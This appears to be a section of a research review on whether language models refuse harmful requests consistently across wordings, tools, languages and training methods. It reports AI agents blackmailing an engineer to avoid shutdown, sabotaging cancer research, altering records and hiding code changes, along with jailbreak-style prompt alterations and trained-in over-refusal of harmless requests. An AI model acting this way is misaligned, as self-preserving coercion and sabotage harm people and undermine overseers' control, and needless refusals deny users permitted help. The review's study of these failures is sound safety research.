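Framing made little difference to Opus 4.7, which refused between 94% and 100% of prompts under every framing when the benchmark's more sensitive prompts are included. Amazon Nova Pro refused less than 1% of these prompts under four framings and 87% under the fifth. Opus 4.7 was much more consistent largely because it refused nearly everything. As with facts, consistency means little unless we also measure whether the responses are right.

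Some apparent refusals come from a content filter rather than the model. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of harmless puzzles, reports that Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles in a formal version but accepted some in prose. It also reports that a content filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts to give puzzles to Claude Fable 5.1, which did very well on the 14 that got through. Users may see little difference between a filter's block and a model's refusal, but only the refusal is evidence about what the model has learned.

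### From chat to action

Many models now work as agents that can use tools to do things such as send a payment or change a record. An agent that has learned to answer a request with "I can't help with that" may still carry it out if it has the tools.

To test this, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and a version with tools. A tool call counted as unsafe if it broke one of 20 fixed rules, for example by asking for protected data or skipping a required authorization. These rules wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of runs on harmless requests. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

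| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call on requests it refused in chat | Unsafe tool call on requests it didn't refuse in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model was safer with tools on the requests it had refused in chat, so the refusals carried over to some extent. Qwen's refusals in chat, however, only weakly predicted what it would do with tools. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low rates are less reassuring than they look.

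The versions with tools also mentioned the tools by name, so the comparison mixes a change in wording with a change in what the model can do. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by using identical prompts, and it also found that models with tools committed violations on prompts they had refused in text. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports weaker refusals with tools in models that read images. Showing these models the original request and image again before their final response partly restored the refusals, so the problem may arise partly because the request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate.

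*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. When tested as agents in fictional scenarios, these models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think this was largely because nearly all of the models' training to avoid harm had consisted of chats without tools. When they added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the same kind of training chats, a model improved somewhat faster on the agent tests, even though the tools were of no use in those chats.

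In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. Models also answered differently when asked what "Claude" believes than when asked what "you" believe, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. The first result may not be a failure to recognise an alias, since a new name can be a reason for the model to think it should play a different character. But a developer wants the model to refuse to commit blackmail whatever name it is given.

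Training a model to refuse harmful requests in chat can also make it call tools less often for such requests. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on just 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. Three of the models then called tools less often for harmful requests, while still calling them for 95% to 99% of harmless ones. A fourth, Llama-3.2-3B, called tools less often for both kinds of request, and its rate for harmless ones fell to 81%. The researchers trained each model only once, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between models is due to chance.

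### Recognising harm without refusing

A model may fail to refuse a harmful request because it doesn't detect the harm, or because it detects the harm but doesn't act on it. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) compared these explanations by translating the same requests into 23 languages. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages common on the web, but only 43.9% in the rarest ones.

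To test whether the models still detected harm, Aziz and colleagues recorded the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless requests in the ten common languages. They subtracted the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a direction, then scored the harmfulness of new requests by how far their activity lay along it. In most of the other languages, a harmful request had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a harmless one, even in some where the model seldom refused.

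However, harmful requests scored lower in the rare languages. With invented numbers, suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5. In English, harmful requests average 8 and harmless ones 2. In another language, they average 4 and −1. The two kinds of request are almost as easy to tell apart, but a typical harmful one now scores below 5, so the model doesn't refuse it.

If this explanation is right, raising the score should restore refusals, and it often did. Aziz and colleagues also trained a classifier on the common languages and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each rare language. They raised the score when the classifier labeled a request harmful and removed the harmfulness signal when it didn't. This widened the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points. Some harmful requests still got an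 answer after the score was raised, so a low score isn't the only cause.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a similar split in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages. In its middle layers, the direction for harm in English had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 would mean identical) with the direction in each of five Indian languages. The parts that produce a refusal were much less alike. Sarvam-30B contains many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and uses a few of them for each token. In a middle layer, five to seven of the ten experts most closely associated with harm in English were also among the top ten for each Indian language, compared with at most two in the last layer.

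Strengthening the shared signal while the model wrote its response made it refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had otherwise answered, and only 4% of harmless ones. Kompella and Mahajan studied only one model in this depth, although they found the same loss of overlap between experts in a second model.

Both papers suggest that recognising harm generalises across languages better than refusing does. In the terms used for facts, the model has mostly learned the equivalence but doesn't make full use of it. This is somewhat encouraging, because a developer may be able to connect refusal to something the model already represents instead of teaching it separately in every language. The finding may not extend to obscure names, because a translated request still describes what the user wants, while a name may reveal nothing unless the model knows what it refers to.

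### Training for the same response

A direct remedy is to train a model to respond the same way to prompts that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of this at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Both start by pairing a plain request with the same request plus extra text that tends to change the model's response.

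The first version trains on responses. The model answers the plain request, and the researchers then fine-tune it to give that same answer, y, to the altered prompt, x′. The training error is

L = −log p(y | x′),

which is small when the model gives y a high probability. Because the answers come from the model itself, developers don't have to write the right responses by hand or update them whenever their guidelines change.

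The second version trains on the model's internal activity. It compares the activity on the altered prompt with the original activity on the plain prompt, over the closing words the two prompts share, and penalises the squared difference.

Irpan and colleagues trained only on harmful requests that the model had refused in plain form and answered in altered form, which gave them between 830 and 1,330 pairs per model. The tests included kinds of alteration that the model had not seen in training. These are the percentages for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking switched off:

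| Training | Harmful requests answered, first test | Harmful requests answered, second test | Harmless requests answered, first test | Harmless requests answered, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Same response | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| Same internal activity | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |

Training for the same response nearly eliminated the failures on the first test, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in the last column, almost all of which it had answered before. The two harmless tests have only 86 and 105 prompts, and these resemble harmful ones on purpose, so ordinary users would see far fewer mistaken refusals. Irpan and colleagues also left out the training that developers usually add to make a model answer harmless requests of this kind, so that they could compare the methods on their own. An increase in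 refusals this large isn't inevitable. With Gemma 3 27B, the same method cut answers to harmful requests on the first test from 76.4% to 11.0%, left the first harmless score unchanged at 93.0% and lowered the second from 97.1% to 89.4%.

Consistency training can help with honesty as well as refusals. It also made models less likely to agree with a user's wrong answer, a habit called sycophancy. Gemma 3 4B avoided the wrong answer 62.1% of the time before training, 74.0% after training on responses and 73.3% after training on internal activity.

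Irpan and colleagues also compared the two methods' effects inside Gemma 3 4B during the sycophancy training, and found that training for the same response moved the model's internal activity on the two prompts further apart. So a model can learn to respond identically to two prompts without representing them more alike. This doesn't show that the response will fail on new wordings, but it is a reason to test wordings unlike the training pairs.

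Consistency training teaches a model to repeat whatever it does on the plain request, so it can make the model consistently unsafe. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by removing pairs where the original response was bad. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites later work in which such training made existing misbehaviour worse.

A model can also be too consistent. If it learns to ignore extra text, it may ignore text that matters, such as a patient's age in a question about a dose. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that their tests for it were not exhaustive. A drug's name can matter too, since Inderal LA is a slow-release form of Inderal. The training therefore needs pairs of prompts where the response should change as well as pairs where it shouldn't.

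### Policies and reasons

Another approach is to train a model to reason about a written policy before it answers. OpenAI has trained some of its reasoning models this way and calls the method deliberative alignment. The model learns the text of the policy, recalls the relevant parts in its thinking, and works out how they apply to the request. This could make its behaviour depend less on wording because thinking brings the stored policy into the model's context, as it does with facts. But the model still has to recall the right part of the policy and recognise what the request is about.

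Gupta and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how much it helps to have the rules in context, although their models were not trained to reason about a policy. Some prompts began with explicit safety constraints, and others with only a neutral description of the model's role. Among requests refused in chat, the constraints reduced the share that led to an unsafe tool call from 37% to 11% for Llama, from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen. For Mistral the share hardly changed (25% and 23%). So a rule in the prompt can help a great deal, but some models still often fail to apply it.

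Developers can also teach a model the reasons for a policy, hoping it will apply them to cases no rule mentions. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. It replaces a list of separate principles with a document that mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether training examples work better on Claude Sonnet 4 when they include reasons. They began with about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a temptation much like those in the agent tests and didn't give in. Training on these examples reduced misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples, using instructions that led the AI to discuss its values and ethical obligations as well as act properly. After training on the best of these sets, the rate was about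 3%.

A very different set of examples worked just as well with far less text. In these chats, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. The AI had nothing to gain and no tools to use, yet training on them improved its behaviour as an agent. The quality of the advice was crucial. The misbehaviour rate was 19% without the final step of data preparation, in which a model rewrote each response to fit the constitution better.

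In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvements from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results are good evidence that training can carry over to very different situations, but weaker evidence that reasons work better than rules. The main comparison was between good behaviour with and without an explanation. No experiment compared a model trained on a list of rules with one trained on the reasons for those rules. The rewritten responses may also have been better in ways other than their reasoning.

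In a further experiment that better isolates the effect of reasons, Anthropic researchers taught each model a different written account of the values behind certain preferences about cheese. They then fine-tuned all the models on identical examples of those preferences. Each model went on to express values in line with its account, even in unrelated areas such as art and transportation. The accounts had less effect without the examples. Models can therefore generalise differently from the same examples, depending on what they have learned about the reasons behind those examples.

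Such broad effects are evidence against the view that each behaviour stays tied to its training examples. They can also be unwanted, as when a model trained on old bird names behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century. A developer needs the training to carry over to the right cases, and a test on the trained wording can't show whether it has.

### What a test over many wordings can show

Suppose a model behaves properly on 99% of wordings, and someone makes the same request in 20 ways. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

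1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%.

Suppose each wording of a request has a 1% chance of failing, and a user tries 20 wordings. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one wording fails is about 18%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that a request fails under every wording or under none, the chance is 1%. Across 1,000 requests, about 182 would fail at least once in the first case, while 10 would fail every time in the second. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, so a developer who reports only the average leaves out much of what a persistent user could achieve.

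Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, provide some evidence on how correlated failures are, though not failures of safety. Their benchmark has 544 simple questions, many of them about images, in 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a different order of clauses. Each model answers every question six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers drawn at random are all right is

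C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. One wrong answer in six reduces this from 1 to 5/15, or a third. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score, which is the chance that all 16 answers drawn are right.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average family score was 86%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% correctly on a single try and had a family score of 92.4%. If all 16 answers had been independent, its family score would have been about 70% (0.978¹⁶).

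It did better than that because its repeated answers to the same question were nearly always all right or all wrong. The chance of four right answers to one question was 97.5%, barely below its score on a single try. Its answers to different questions in the same family were close to independent, since full independence would have given a family score of 90.4% (0.975⁴) and the actual score was 92.4%. For a model like this, repeating a question therefore provides very little new information, while asking a variant provides almost as much as asking an unrelated question.

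Kelly and colleagues found the same weak correlation between variants in all of the top 12 models, ranging from 0.09 to 0.20, where 0 would mean independence. If safety failures were correlated to the same degree, the chance of at least one failure in 20 wordings would be roughly 7% to 11%, assuming a beta-binomial distribution, a standard model for correlated outcomes. That is well below the 18% for independent failures, but still many times the 1% chance of failure on a single wording.

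These figures may not apply directly to refusals. The variants often have different answers, so they are not all equivalent in the sense used for facts, and one may be harder than the others. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Refusals depend on different abilities and may be more or less closely linked across wordings than these answers are.

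Models often failed on the same variant of a question. In one family of four questions, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same one and mostly got the other three right. If safety failures follow this pattern, wordings that caused trouble for one model would be useful for testing the next model.

Claude Opus 5.5 mistakenly refused only 1.6% of the time on the benchmark's harmless tasks, but this lowered its family score by 4.4 points, from 67.4% to 63.0%.

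A model that passes every wording in a test may still fail on others. If it failed on 14% of wordings, it would still pass 20 independent ones about 5% of the time. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 300 independent wordings without a failure. Paraphrases written by one language model are unlikely to be independent, so even more might be necessary. The calculation also assumes that the test wordings are a fair sample of those people will use, but someone trying to get a harmful answer can keep looking for a wording that works.

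Safe behavior in tested situations also doesn't always carry over to new ones. After training on scenarios like those in a blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios. After progress on the original blackmail tests, Anthropic explored new simulated workplaces and found agents that altered records or hid a code change.
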